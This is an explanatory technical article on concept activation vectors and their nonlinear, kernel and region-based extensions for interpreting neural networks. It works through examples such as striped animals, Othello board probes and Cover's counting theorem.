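# Nonlinear, kernel and region-based generalizations of concept activation vectors

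## What a concept activation vector is and what it assumes

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction inside a neural network that represents a concept a person can name, such as "stripes" or "red". Researchers use CAVs to test whether a trained network relies on that concept, for example whether stripes make an image classifier more likely to answer "zebra". *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method as an alternative to saliency maps, which mark the pixels that matter most in a single image and leave the user to guess what those pixels have in common. With a CAV, the user chooses a concept by supplying examples of it and gets one number for a whole class of images. The network does not need retraining, and the concept need not have been a label in its training data.

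Kim and colleagues describe an interpretation as a function from a network's internal values to a space of human concepts, and they chose a linear function for the CAV method. That choice is still common, but it is also the one later researchers have tried hardest to relax. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) calls the CAV method foundational for concept-based explanation, and lists concept activation regions and concept gradients as extensions to concepts that a flat boundary cannot capture.

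### From examples to a vector

To compute a CAV, the user splits the network at one layer into an encoder, e, which is the part before the split, and a head, l, which is the part after it. The encoder turns an input x into a list of d numbers, h = e(x), which is the representation of x at that layer. The head turns h into the network's outputs, f(x) = l(h). The output for a class k, such as "zebra", is l_k(h). Kim and colleagues use the logit as this output, which is the raw class score before the network converts its scores into probabilities.

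The user then collects a concept set, made up of positive examples that show the concept and negative examples that do not. The set can be small. With thirty pictures per concept from an image search engine, Kim and colleagues found that "arms" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. The negatives are usually random images, but they can also be examples of rival concepts, such as dots and meshes when the concept is stripes. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Concept Activation Vectors* that a CAV can depend strongly on a rather arbitrary set of negatives.

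The user passes both groups through the encoder and fits a linear classifier to their representations. The classifier has a weight vector w and a number b, chosen so that w · h + b is positive for the positive examples and negative for the rest. The points where this sum equals zero form a hyperplane, which in two dimensions is a straight line. The CAV, v, is perpendicular to the hyperplane and points to the positive side. In practice it is w, often scaled to length one. Linear methods in use include support vector machines, logistic regression and the difference between the two group means, and they can give different values of v.

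The sensitivity of class k to the concept at an input x is the rate at which the class output l_k changes as the representation h moves along v. It equals the dot product S_k(x) = v · ∇l_k(h), where ∇l_k(h) is the gradient of the class output with respect to h. If the gradient is (2, −1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards the concept raises the output.

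The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of a class's examples whose sensitivity is positive. If a small step along the stripes vector raises the zebra output for 90 of 100 zebra images, the score is 0.9. A score near 1 means that the concept mostly raises the class output, a score near 0 means that it mostly lowers it, and a score near 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect.

A CAV can be fitted to any two sets of images, even random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the vector many times, typically 500, against different random negatives, and accept a concept only if a t-test rules out an average score of 0.5. In one network, this removed a spuriously high score for "dotted" on the zebra class. Counting signs remains a weakness. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a concept has little effect, its sensitivities are close to zero, so tiny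 changes in v flip many of their signs at once. More examples make the vector steadier, but the score can stay as unstable as before.

### Three assumptions in one vector

Representing a concept by a single vector v means making three assumptions about the layer. It helps to distinguish them because the newer methods drop different ones.

One assumption behind concept activation vectors is that a flat boundary, or hyperplane, can separate the representations of a concept's positive examples from those of its negative examples, a property called linear separability. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) object in *Concept Activation Regions* that ordinary training doesn't push a network to make concepts linearly separable, because it doesn't use concept labels. A layer can separate the network's classes without separating a concept that cuts across them. They instead use a kernel classifier, which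 classifies a representation by how close it lies to the positive and negative examples. The concept then occupies a region of the representation space, which may be curved or in several pieces.

CAVs also assume that the concept's direction is the same at every point. Because v does not depend on h, a step "towards stripes" is the same for a zebra and a deckchair, and any difference in sensitivity between two inputs has to come from the head. At the last hidden layer of a typical classifier, the head is linear, so the gradient of the logit is constant, every input has the same sensitivity, and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, left that layer out of their synthetic CAV test for this reason. Their method replaces v with the gradient of a concept function q at each point, where q can be any differentiable function that predicts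 the concept. If q is linear, its gradient is v everywhere and the result agrees with CAV sensitivity up to a scaling factor.

Assuming a constant direction is stronger than assuming a flat boundary. If the gradient of q points the same way everywhere, then q depends on h only through v · h, so its boundary must be flat. But the gradient can change direction even when the boundary is flat. For example, if h has coordinates h₁ and h₂, then q(h) = h₁(1 + h₂²) changes sign along the straight line h₁ = 0, but its gradient, (1 + h₂², 2h₁h₂), turns as h moves away from that line. A linear classifier would classify every point correctly for this concept, but its single v would differ from the gradient's direction at most points. A curved boundary has no single normal, so concept activation regions, which allow curved boundaries, drop both assumptions. Crabbé and van der Schaar note that each point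 still has a local CAV, which is the gradient of a smooth score comparing closeness to the positives with closeness to the negatives.

In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested how well the assumption of a constant direction holds in the final-layer representations of 46 image encoders. They divided each concept into "regimes", which are visually dissimilar groups of pictures. For example, the change from two to three appears in handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and spheres. Within a regime, they matched each "two" to a nearby "three", took the difference between the two representations, and measured its cosine with the average of the other differences (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones). They then repeated the comparison using the average direction from a different regime.

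| Change | Within a regime | Across regimes |
|---|---|---|
| Two to three | 100% | 46.9% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| Ancient to modern | 100% | 81.7% |

*Share of cases, over 46 encoders, in which the alignment beat a random baseline, from Sonthalia and colleagues.*

Alignment can beat the baseline and still be weak. For the change from two to three, a CLIP model (a network trained to match images with captions) had cosines of 0.51 to 0.74 within regimes but only 0.08 to 0.29 across them. A network trained on ordinary class labels never got above 0.05 across regimes. Encoders with stronger alignment within regimes also tended to have stronger alignment across them, so the assumption may become safer as models improve. At present it seems to hold only for some concepts in some models.

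A concept can be linearly separable even if it changes the representation in different directions in different contexts. Suppose that raising a third finger moves the representation along one axis, and writing a 3 instead of a 2 moves it along a perpendicular axis. The diagonal between these axes has a positive component along both, so a single hyperplane with its normal along the diagonal can separate twos from threes in both cases, even though the normal doesn't match the direction of change in either case.

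The remaining assumption is that one dimension is enough to represent a concept. Projecting onto v reduces each representation h to a single number, v · h, and discards any information about the concept in the other d − 1 dimensions. That may be fine for a yes-or-no concept like stripes, but it is harder to defend for a concept with many values, such as the days of the week. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that recover many-valued concepts, uses this example. Its standard for a good concept representation is that one can extract from it all the information about the concept and none about anything else.

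Subspace methods replace the line with a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) describes finding such a space by clustering the representations, then taking the main directions of variation in each cluster as the axes of a concept. These methods allow a concept to have more than one dimension, but they are still linear. *MAxBench* counts even an affine subspace, which can be shifted away from the origin, as globally linear, and uses "non-linear manifold" only for shapes that no affine subspace can describe.

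### Presence and influence

A concept can be present in a layer without influencing the output. It is present if it can be read from the representation, which is usually tested by measuring a concept classifier's accuracy on held-out examples. Evidence that the concept influences the output has to involve the head. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor and colleagues treat these as separate questions, using the accuracy of the CAV's classifier to assess presence and the sensitivities to assess influence.

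A concept can be linearly detectable in a representation without affecting the class output. Suppose the representation has two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, the class output is h₁, and the concept depends only on h₂. A linear classifier can then detect the concept perfectly, but the gradient of the output is (1, 0) and v is (0, 1), so the sensitivity is zero. The TCAV score is also zero, because it counts only positive sensitivities. A concept with no influence therefore gets the same score as one that always lowers the class output.

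Kim and colleagues found the opposite case in a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. One type of aneurysm had a fairly high TCAV score for the mild grade, although it is a sign of a more severe grade and appears more often in those cases. The network frequently mistook mild cases for moderate ones, which is consistent with the score. A count of how often mild cases show that aneurysm would have suggested a low score instead.

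Kim and colleagues also checked TCAV against an approximate ground truth for how much a concept influences a network. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and varied how often a random word replaced the correct caption. A network that depends on the captions should do badly on pictures without them, so its accuracy on such pictures shows roughly how much it relied on the captions. The TCAV scores closely matched this accuracy. For cabs, the picture mattered more than the caption in all four networks, and for cucumbers, the picture's score rose as the captions became less reliable. This is good evidence that TCAV measures influence, though it comes from only four networks and from concepts that were easy to tell apart.

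Some of the newer methods measure whether a concept is present in a class's examples, and others estimate its influence on the model's output. The main score for concept activation regions, the TCAR score, is the share of a class's examples whose representations lie inside the region. It measures presence, since the calculation doesn't use the model's head. Concept gradients combine the gradient of the concept function with that of the model's output, and are meant to estimate influence. Because TCAV is also meant to estimate influence, a TCAR score and a TCAV score can differ for the same class and concept without either being wrong.

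### The CUB bird dataset

Crabbé and van der Schaar test their method on Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, as do Bai and colleagues. According to the dataset's technical report, *CUB 200 2011*, the images came from Flickr, and each is labelled for 312 yes-or-no attributes. These attributes fall into 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15. Caltech cautions that the test images may overlap with the training data of networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large and widely used image collection.

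Both teams process the attributes with a procedure from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), which was meant to clean up noisy labels, since a single crowdworker with no expertise in birds had labelled each image. The procedure takes a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crow pictures have the label "black wings", every crow picture gets it. It then keeps only the 112 attributes that at least 10 species have after the vote.

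The vote removes noise, but it also gives every image of a species identical concept labels, whatever the photograph shows. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the labels before and after the vote and found that only about 82% of image–concept pairs agree, rising to about 84% where the crowdworkers were most certain. Some disagreements come from crowdworkers' mistakes, some from real differences between the sexes or plumages of one species, and some from body parts that are out of view. A model that recognises the species can get all 112 voted labels right without using the parts of the image that show the belly or the wings. A concept classifier with high accuracy on CUB may therefore have found the concept in the representation, or only the species.

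## When a concept is not linearly separable in a layer

Crabbé and van der Schaar use a classifier for tigers, zebras, lions and cows, and the concept "stripes", to illustrate how a layer can separate classes but not a concept. In a numerical version small enough to check by hand, the representation h has two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, the encoder maps each kind of animal to one corner of a square, and the head computes four linear class outputs.

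| Animal | h | Stripes | Tiger output, h₁ + h₂ | Zebra output, −h₁ − h₂ | Lion output, h₁ − h₂ | Cow output, −h₁ + h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | (1, 1) | yes | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Zebra | (−1, −1) | yes | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lion | (1, −1) | no | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Cow | (−1, 1) | no | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

In every row, the largest output belongs to the correct class. The boundary between any two classes is a straight line. For example, the tiger and lion outputs are equal where h₂ = 0.

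No straight line separates the striped animals from the others. A linear classifier would need weights w₁ and w₂ and a number b that make w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b positive for both the tiger and the zebra. Adding those two conditions cancels the weights and leaves 2b > 0. The same expression must be negative for the lion and the cow, and adding their conditions leaves 2b < 0. No b satisfies both inequalities.

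The CAV depends on how the user computes it. The difference between the group means is zero, because both means are (0, 0). Logistic regression trained on equal numbers of each animal also gives zero weights. Any line classifies at most three of the four animals correctly. For instance, the line h₁ + h₂ = 1 separates the tiger from the other three animals. Its accuracy is 75%, but v is then proportional to (1, 1), which points from the zebra towards the tiger. A step along v raises the tiger output and lowers the zebra output, so the TCAV score for "stripes" is 1 for tigers and 0 for zebras. A user would conclude that stripes make the network less likely to answer "zebra".

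The concept is still easy to read from this layer with a nonlinear concept function. For example, the product q(h) = h₁h₂ is 1 for both striped animals and −1 for the other two. The concept may also become linearly separable in a later layer. Once the network converts its four outputs into probabilities, the probabilities of "tiger" and "zebra" add up to about 0.79 for a striped animal and 0.21 for an unstriped one, so a threshold on that sum separates the two groups with a flat boundary. Linear separability therefore depends on the layer as well as the concept.

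### Scattered clusters

A hyperplane can separate any two finite sets of points unless some weighted average of the positive points coincides with some weighted average of the negative points. No hyperplane can separate the striped tiger and zebra from the unstriped lion and cow, because the two pairs have the same midpoint.

A concept's examples can be scattered and still be linearly separable from the rest. If the zebra sat at (1, 3) instead, it would still be some distance from the tiger, but the line h₁ + h₂ = 1 would separate the two of them from the lion and the cow. An extra dimension can also make the groups separable. If the representation had a third coordinate, equal to 0.1 for the tiger and zero for the rest, the four points would no longer lie in one plane, so a flat boundary could separate them under any labeling. The gap between the striped and unstriped groups would be only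 about 0.05, though, so a little noise in the third coordinate would close it.

Crabbé and van der Schaar's example shows that a good classifier can have a concept with no flat boundary, but not how often this happens. A few tight clusters in a layer with hundreds of dimensions will usually be linearly separable. Separation is more likely to fail when there are many clusters, when they are wide, or when they all lie close to a low-dimensional flat space.

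### Ordered attributes on a curve

Some concepts are stages in a progression, such as "wavy" between straight and coily hair. If the stages' representations lie along a straight line, no flat boundary can separate a middle stage from both ends, because the middle is a weighted average of the ends. If the path bends, a flat boundary can sometimes separate them. For example, if the stages lie at points (t, t²) on a parabola, with t running from −1 to 1, the horizontal line h₂ = 0.25 separates the middle half from both ends.

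A bend doesn't make every concept linearly separable. A straight line crosses a parabola at most twice, so it cannot separate values whose labels keep alternating. Four consecutive counts on the parabola, labelled odd or even, form the same arrangement as the four animals.

A bend always violates the assumption that the concept's direction is constant. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) describe concepts that are linearly identifiable but not linearly traversable, meaning a flat boundary can recognise each stage but no single direction leads through all of them. A well-known example is the days of the week, which form a circle in some language models. Butt and colleagues looked for visual examples in FLUX.1, a text-to-image model.

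For each concept, they wrote five prompts that differed only in the stage, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily for hair. They generated all five images from the same initial noise so that the rest of the picture changed as little as possible, and repeated this for hundreds of noise patterns. The representation they studied was the update that block 18 of the network adds to each patch of the image. Removing that update made the attribute disappear from the picture, so the block influences the output.

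They then drew a line from the average representation of the first stage to that of the last, and used the residual norm to measure how far the three middle stages lay from it. The residual norm is 0 for a stage exactly on the line and 1 for a stage whose displacement is at right angles to it. They fitted the line's direction on 700 noise patterns, evaluated it on others and corrected for sampling noise. The residual norm exceeded 0.4 for every middle stage of every concept and was typically above 0.7.

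Butt and colleagues take this to mean that at best 30% of the displacement to a middle stage lies along the straight direction. The 30% figure fits a residual norm of 0.7 if the norm is a share of squared length. If it is a ratio of lengths, as the word "norm" suggests, the part along the line is √(1 − 0.7²), or about 71% of the length and 51% of the squared length. Some values were closer to 0.4, so "at best" is too strong under either reading. The middle stages are still well off the line, but the line may account for more of the change than the 30% figure implies.

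Butt and colleagues built KANSteer to steer the model along the bend. Its encoder maps a representation to a single number, the position along the concept, and its decoder maps that number back to a point on a curve. The decoder has a separate learned function for each dimension of the representation. Training fits the differences between all pairs of stages and penalises positions in the wrong order. To steer, the user increases the position by a chosen amount and adds the resulting displacement on the curve to the representation. This displacement depends on the starting point, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. If the curve is straight, the two methods are identical.

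| Setting | Match to the intended change | Distance from naturally prompted images | Share of displacement left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model, 1 step | 0.108 → 0.170 | 47.9 → 28.6 | 0.619 → 0.467 |
| Fast model, 4 steps | 0.086 → 0.149 | 38.2 → 28.3 | 0.491 → 0.453 |
| Slower model, 50 steps | 0.053 → 0.110 | 46.7 → 33.8 | 0.544 → 0.481 |
| Fast model, fitted on the first three stages only | 0.050 → 0.110 | 89.1 → 61.7 | 0.694 → 0.547 |

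*Average results for linear steering → KANSteer, from Butt and colleagues. Higher is better in the first column of scores and lower is better in the other two. The scores are directional CLIP similarity, Fréchet inception distance and the fraction of variance unexplained.*

On average, nonlinear steering did better than linear steering on every measure. As steering strength increased, linear steering tended to keep the image at the first stage and then jump to the last, so straight hair suddenly became curly. KANSteer produced wavy hair in between. It also kept its advantage when Butt and colleagues fitted it on three stages and tested it on the remaining two.

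KANSteer's advantage wasn't uniform across concepts. For the seasons, in the fast model with one step, linear steering matched the intended change better for summer and autumn, and it disturbed the image less at all four later stages. The learned curves are also fairly gentle. A straight-line fit accounts for about 75% of the variation in the curve for hair curliness, the most bent, and about 86% for facial expression. Even KANSteer left nearly half of the displacement unexplained, so a single curved coordinate describes these concepts better than a straight one but still incompletely.

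The choice of concept may also cause some of the bending. A chrysalis isn't halfway between a caterpillar and a butterfly in shape or colour, and "season" covers leaves, snow and light, which change at different times. A progression that combines several attributes can follow a bent path even if each attribute has a straight direction.

### Values coded by magnitude

Clusters and curves both keep each value of a concept in its own part of the representation space, but a network can instead store several values in the same directions and distinguish them by magnitude. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues found this in small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a running summary of it. They call this an "onion" representation because the network recovers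 the symbols one after another, as if peeling off layers.

A two-symbol example shows why a flat boundary fails here. Let the symbol a be the vector (1, 0) and b be (0, 1). The network stores a sequence as the vector of its first symbol plus one tenth of the vector of its second.

| Sequence | h | Opening symbol is a | Next symbol is a |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | (1.1, 0) | yes | yes |
| ab | (1, 0.1) | yes | no |
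| ba | (0.1, 1) | no | yes |
| bb | (0, 1.1) | no | no |

All four points lie on the line h₁ + h₂ = 1.1. A threshold at h₁ = 0.5 identifies the opening symbol, but the next symbol alternates along the line, so no single threshold can identify it. Reading it requires identifying the opening symbol, subtracting its vector, and looking at what remains. The network does much the same when it repeats a sequence. Each symbol it outputs becomes its next input, which lets it remove that symbol from the summary.

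Csordás and colleagues trained networks with summaries of 48 to 1,024 dimensions to repeat random sequences of up to nine symbols from an alphabet of 30. All of them learned the task, repeating 95% to 100% of sequences exactly. To find out how each network stored the symbols, they edited the summary and checked whether the network output the sequence that the edit should produce.

Two of the edits assume linear storage. They involve searching for a separate subspace for each symbol, or for each pair of neighbouring symbols, and replacing its contents with those from another sequence. The onion edit subtracts the old symbol's vector and adds the new symbol's vector, both scaled by a factor that depends on the position in the sequence.

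| Dimensions | Subspace per symbol | Subspace per pair | Onion edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

*Accuracy of each edit, averaged over five training runs, from Csordás and colleagues.*

The onion edit works at every size, even where linear edits also work, so its success alone doesn't prove that a network stores symbols by magnitude. The evidence for the two smallest sizes is the contrast between the columns. When Csordás and colleagues stopped the edit from learning how scale changes with position, accuracy at 64 dimensions fell from 87% to 21%.

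A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on a network's representations, could not recover the whole sequence from the 64-dimensional summary, and neither could a small neural network. The probes that worked removed one symbol at a time, and one built specifically for onion representations reached 98%. So when a linear classifier fails, a more flexible one may also fail if it doesn't have the right structure.

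The onion code seems to arise because it saves space. Csordás and colleagues calculate that a separate direction for every symbol in every position would take about 300 directions, while the onion code needs only 30. They suspect that large language models have a similar need to save space, since they pack many features into comparatively few dimensions, but they didn't test this. Onion representations also suit only a narrow kind of task, because they give access to the symbols only in order. The finding is solid for small networks on this task, but there is little reason yet to expect the same code in an image classifier.

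### Cover's counting theorem

The failures so far all occur in spaces with few dimensions relative to the number of things stored there. A theorem by Cover (1965) makes this relation precise. N points in d dimensions can be labelled positive or negative in 2^N ways, and the theorem counts how many of these labellings a hyperplane can separate. The points must be in general position, which means that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on up to no d + 1 on a hyperplane.

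Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, counts the linearly separable labellings of a set of points by adding one point at a time. If a hyperplane that separates the existing points according to their labels can also pass through the new point, moving it slightly puts the new point on either side, so the old labelling yields two new ones. Otherwise, the new point's label is already determined, and the old labelling yields only one. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through the new point removes one degree of freedom, so the number of old labellings that yield two new ones equals the number of separable labellings of the existing points in one dimension fewer.

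Orhan counts only hyperplanes through the origin. Allowing an offset b, as a CAV classifier does, is equivalent to adding one dimension. The number of separable labellings is then

2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, d)],

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. Dividing by 2^N gives the share of labellings that are separable. This share is the same as the probability of getting at most d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

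If N is at most d + 1, the coin is tossed at most d times, so it cannot land heads more than d times and every labelling is separable. If N = 2(d + 1), there are 2d + 1 tosses, and "at most d heads" is exactly as likely as "at most d tails", so half of all labellings are separable. For large d, the share of separable labellings falls steeply around N = 2(d + 1). With four points in two dimensions, as in the animal example, 14 of the 16 labellings (7/8) are separable. The exceptions are "striped" and its opposite.

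Suppose a concept set has 400 examples. In a layer with 2,048 dimensions, a common width for the last hidden layer of an image classifier, a hyperplane can separate any labelling of the examples, even a random one, because 400 is far below d + 1 = 2,049. In a layer with five dimensions, a hyperplane can separate only a fraction of about 6 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ of the possible labellings of the 400 examples. Even with just 12 examples, it can separate only half.

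Perfect separation of a training set in a wide layer is not by itself evidence that the layer represents the concept. In one test, researchers found that 148 concepts were all perfectly separable on their training data, but the significance of this result depends on how many examples they had per dimension. Predicting held-out examples is a much stricter test. Cover found that when the number of training points is below the capacity of the boundary, the label of a new point is likely to be ambiguous, because different hyperplanes that fit the training set give it different labels. For a hyperplane with an offset in 2,048 dimensions, that capacity is about 4,100 points.

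In a wide layer, training accuracy can also make a concept look linearly separable when it is not. Suppose the first two of 2,048 coordinates encode the four animals and the other 2,046 contain random noise. With 400 training pictures, a linear classifier can use the noise to separate striped from unstriped animals perfectly. The noise is different in new pictures, so the classifier's accuracy on them should fall close to 50%, while the product h₁h₂ would still classify every picture correctly.

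Cover's theorem is about all possible labellings, almost none of which correspond to a concept people would recognize. Pictures that share a concept tend to have similar representations, so a real concept can be separable in five dimensions even though a random labelling almost never is. The theorem also assumes that the representations are in general position, which may not be true. If 400 representations in a 2,048-dimensional layer all lie in a five-dimensional flat space, the count for five dimensions applies. The theorem gives a baseline for what a classifier could achieve by chance, but learning about a particular concept in a particular layer requires testing it on new examples.

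### One board under two sets of labels

Whether a concept is linearly separable can also depend on how the researcher defines it. The best-known example is from networks that play Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs and flip the discs they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million randomly generated games to predict which moves were legal next, given only the list of moves so far. They then trained probes on the model's representations to classify each tile as black, white or empty.

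Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20% in every layer, not much better than the 27% they reached on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%. Their error on the random network was 25%, so the probes' own computation doesn't explain their low error on the trained network. Li and colleagues concluded that if the trained network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

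Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network using the labels "mine" (the colour of the player about to move) and "yours" (the opponent's colour) instead of black and white. With these labels, a linear probe did better than the nonlinear probe had with the old ones.

| Probe | Labels | Lowest error, Li and colleagues | Lowest error, Nanda and colleagues |
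|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

The reason is the same as in the animal example. Let h₁ be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let h₂ be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. A disc is black if it is mine on black's turn, at (1, 1), or yours on white's turn, at (−1, −1). It is white at the other two corners. No line separates "black" from "white", just as no line separates the striped animals from the others. The line h₁ = 0 separates "mine" from "yours". In the animal example, the same line separates the big cats (the tiger and the lion) from the zebra and the cow.

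This also explains the size of the linear probes' error. On average, about 47% of tiles hold a disc. A probe that recognised every empty tile but guessed the colour of each disc would be wrong on half of the occupied tiles, or about 23.5% of all tiles. This is close to both error rates for linear probes on black and white, so those probes seem to have detected which tiles were occupied and very little else.

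There is good evidence that the network uses "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding a single vector to the representation in each layer, then checked the network's predictions against the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit and 0.12 with Li and colleagues' more complicated nonlinear edit. Some parts of the network also respond only to the current player's moves, or only to the opponent's.

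Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe correctly found information about black and white in the representation. But it would be a mistake to infer that the network's own variables are nonlinear, because the boundary was curved only because the probe was asked for a combination of two simpler variables. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a model in this way. They also point out that it may be unclear which version of a concept is the natural one. If a network that computes gravity has a neuron equal to the square of a distance, one could call it a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and Newton's law uses squared distance.

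Redefining a concept can sometimes make it linear, so it is worth considering other definitions before turning to a nonlinear method. This doesn't work for the onion networks, because the task requires the symbol in a given position, and no renaming of the symbols gives each position its own subspace. A new definition may also fail to answer the original question, since a user who wants to know about stripes may have no use for an answer about big cats. It is also unclear how often this problem arises in large models. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, knew of no pretrained large language model in which researchers had found a nonlinear representation of a variable that the model uses in its computation. However, most methods for finding such variables test only for linear representations, which may partly explain why no nonlinear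 ones had been found.

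## Concept activation regions: learning a region with a kernel classifier

When no hyperplane separates a concept and no other definition of the concept is suitable, a user can fit a nonlinear boundary. Crabbé and van der Schaar's method uses the same concept set as a CAV and leaves the network unchanged, but replaces the linear classifier with a kernel classifier. The concept activation region (CAR) is the part of the representation space that this classifier assigns to the concept.

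### Concept smoothness

Crabbé and van der Schaar assume "concept smoothness" instead of linear separability. They adapt the idea from semi-supervised learning, which trains on mostly unlabeled data. A layer is smooth with respect to a concept if its representation space divides into two parts, one where positive examples greatly outnumber negative ones and one where the reverse holds. Representations that lie close together in a densely populated area must also fall in the same part. Either part can have several pieces, so the region for "stripes" can include both the tiger and the zebra although they are at opposite corners of the square.

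Crabbé and van der Schaar treat linear separability as a special case of smoothness in which a hyperplane separates the two parts. This holds when there is a gap around the hyperplane, but may fail without one. For example, a layer could order animals by weight along a line, with no gap at the average. A hyperplane would then separate "heavier than average" from the rest, but close neighbours on either side of it would have different labels. The definition also doesn't quantify "close" or "greatly outnumber". In practice, the user tests for smoothness by fitting a classifier and measuring its accuracy on new examples.

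### Kernels and concept density

A kernel, κ, is a function that measures how close two representations are. The usual choice for concept regions is the Gaussian kernel,

κ(h, h′) = exp(−γ‖h − h′‖²),

where ‖h − h′‖ is the distance between h and h′. It equals 1 when they coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The positive number γ sets how fast it falls. With a large γ, only very near examples count.

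The concept density at h is the average closeness of h to the positive examples minus its average closeness to the negative ones:

ρ(h) = (1/N) Σ κ(h, pᵢ) − (1/N) Σ κ(h, nᵢ).

Here p₁ to p_N are the representations of the positive examples, and n₁ to n_N are those of the negative examples. In the four-animal example, the positives are the tiger and the zebra, so N = 2, and γ = 1.

| Point h | Closeness to tiger | to zebra | to lion | to cow | Density |
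|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger (1, 1) | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.48 |
| Lion (1, −1) | 0.018 | 0.018 | 1 | 0.0003 | −0.48 |
| Centre (0, 0) | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0 |
| Far corner (5, 5) | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The simplest classifier, called a Parzen window classifier, predicts the concept wherever the density is positive. In this example the density is 2 exp(−2 − h₁² − h₂²) sinh(2h₁) sinh(2h₂), which is positive exactly where h₁h₂ is positive. The classifier therefore has the same boundary as the product q(h) = h₁h₂, even though it was not given that product as a feature.

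The last two rows of the table show that a density near zero is ambiguous. The centre is equally close to positives and negatives, while the far corner is not close to any example. The sign of the density still puts the far corner in the "stripes" region, because of a closeness to the tiger of only about 10⁻¹⁴.

### The support vector classifier

Schölkopf explains in *The Kernel Trick for Distances* that many kernels can be written as a dot product, κ(h, h′) = φ(h) · φ(h′), where φ maps into another space called the feature space. An algorithm that needs only dot products can therefore work in the feature space without computing φ.

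For example, in two dimensions the kernel (h · h′)² equals the dot product of φ(h) = (h₁², √2 h₁h₂, h₂²) with φ(h′). This map sends the tiger and the zebra to the same point, (1, √2, 1), and the lion and the cow to (1, −√2, 1). A flat boundary in the feature space separates the two points, which corresponds to a curved or broken boundary in the original space. The Gaussian kernel works the same way, but its feature space has infinitely many dimensions.

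Concept regions are therefore closer relatives of CAVs than they look. The density at h is the dot product of φ(h) with the difference between the two group means in the feature space, which makes it the counterpart of a CAV computed from group means. A support vector machine, another common way to compute a CAV, has a counterpart too, and Crabbé and van der Schaar use it to define the region. Their reason is speed, since computing the density means comparing h with every example in the concept set. The support vector classifier assigns h to the concept if

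Σ αᵢ κ(h, pᵢ) − Σ α′ᵢ κ(h, nᵢ) + β > 0.

Each example now has its own nonnegative weight, αᵢ or α′ᵢ, and the sum has an offset β. Training maximizes the margin between the two groups in the feature space, while keeping the total weight of the positive examples equal to that of the negative ones. Examples far from the boundary get a weight of zero, so only the remaining examples, called support vectors, contribute to the sum. For the four animals, symmetry makes all the weights equal, at about 1.04, and β zero. The left side is then a multiple of the density, so the region does not change.

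The number of examples that drop out depends on the layer. *FastCAV* (2025) reports counts for support vector machines that separate 50 concept images from 50 random ones, using layers with 100,000 to 1.1 million activations in seven image networks. On average, 52% to 88% of the concept images and 79% to nearly 100% of the random images were support vectors. Those classifiers computed CAVs, but a kernel classifier in such a layer may also drop too few examples to save much time.

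The support vector classifier's output can also differ in sign from the density. Suppose a representation is a single number, the positives are at −0.5 and 0.5, the negatives are at 0 and 10, and γ = 1. The density at 0 is 0.78 − 0.50 = 0.28, so the Parzen window misclassifies the negative example at 0. A support vector classifier classifies all four examples correctly by giving that example a weight of 17.5, each positive a weight of 9.8, and the negative at 10 a weight of 2.2, with an offset of 1.2.

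With a Gaussian kernel and no limit on the weights, a support vector classifier can fit any labels on any set of distinct points. A hyperplane can do this only when the layer has enough dimensions for the number of examples. High training accuracy is therefore not evidence for a concept region, even in a layer with few dimensions. Users normally set an error penalty, which caps the weights and makes the boundary smoother but lets some training examples fall on the wrong side. With a cap of 1, the default in the Python library scikit-learn, the negative example at 0 is back inside the region.

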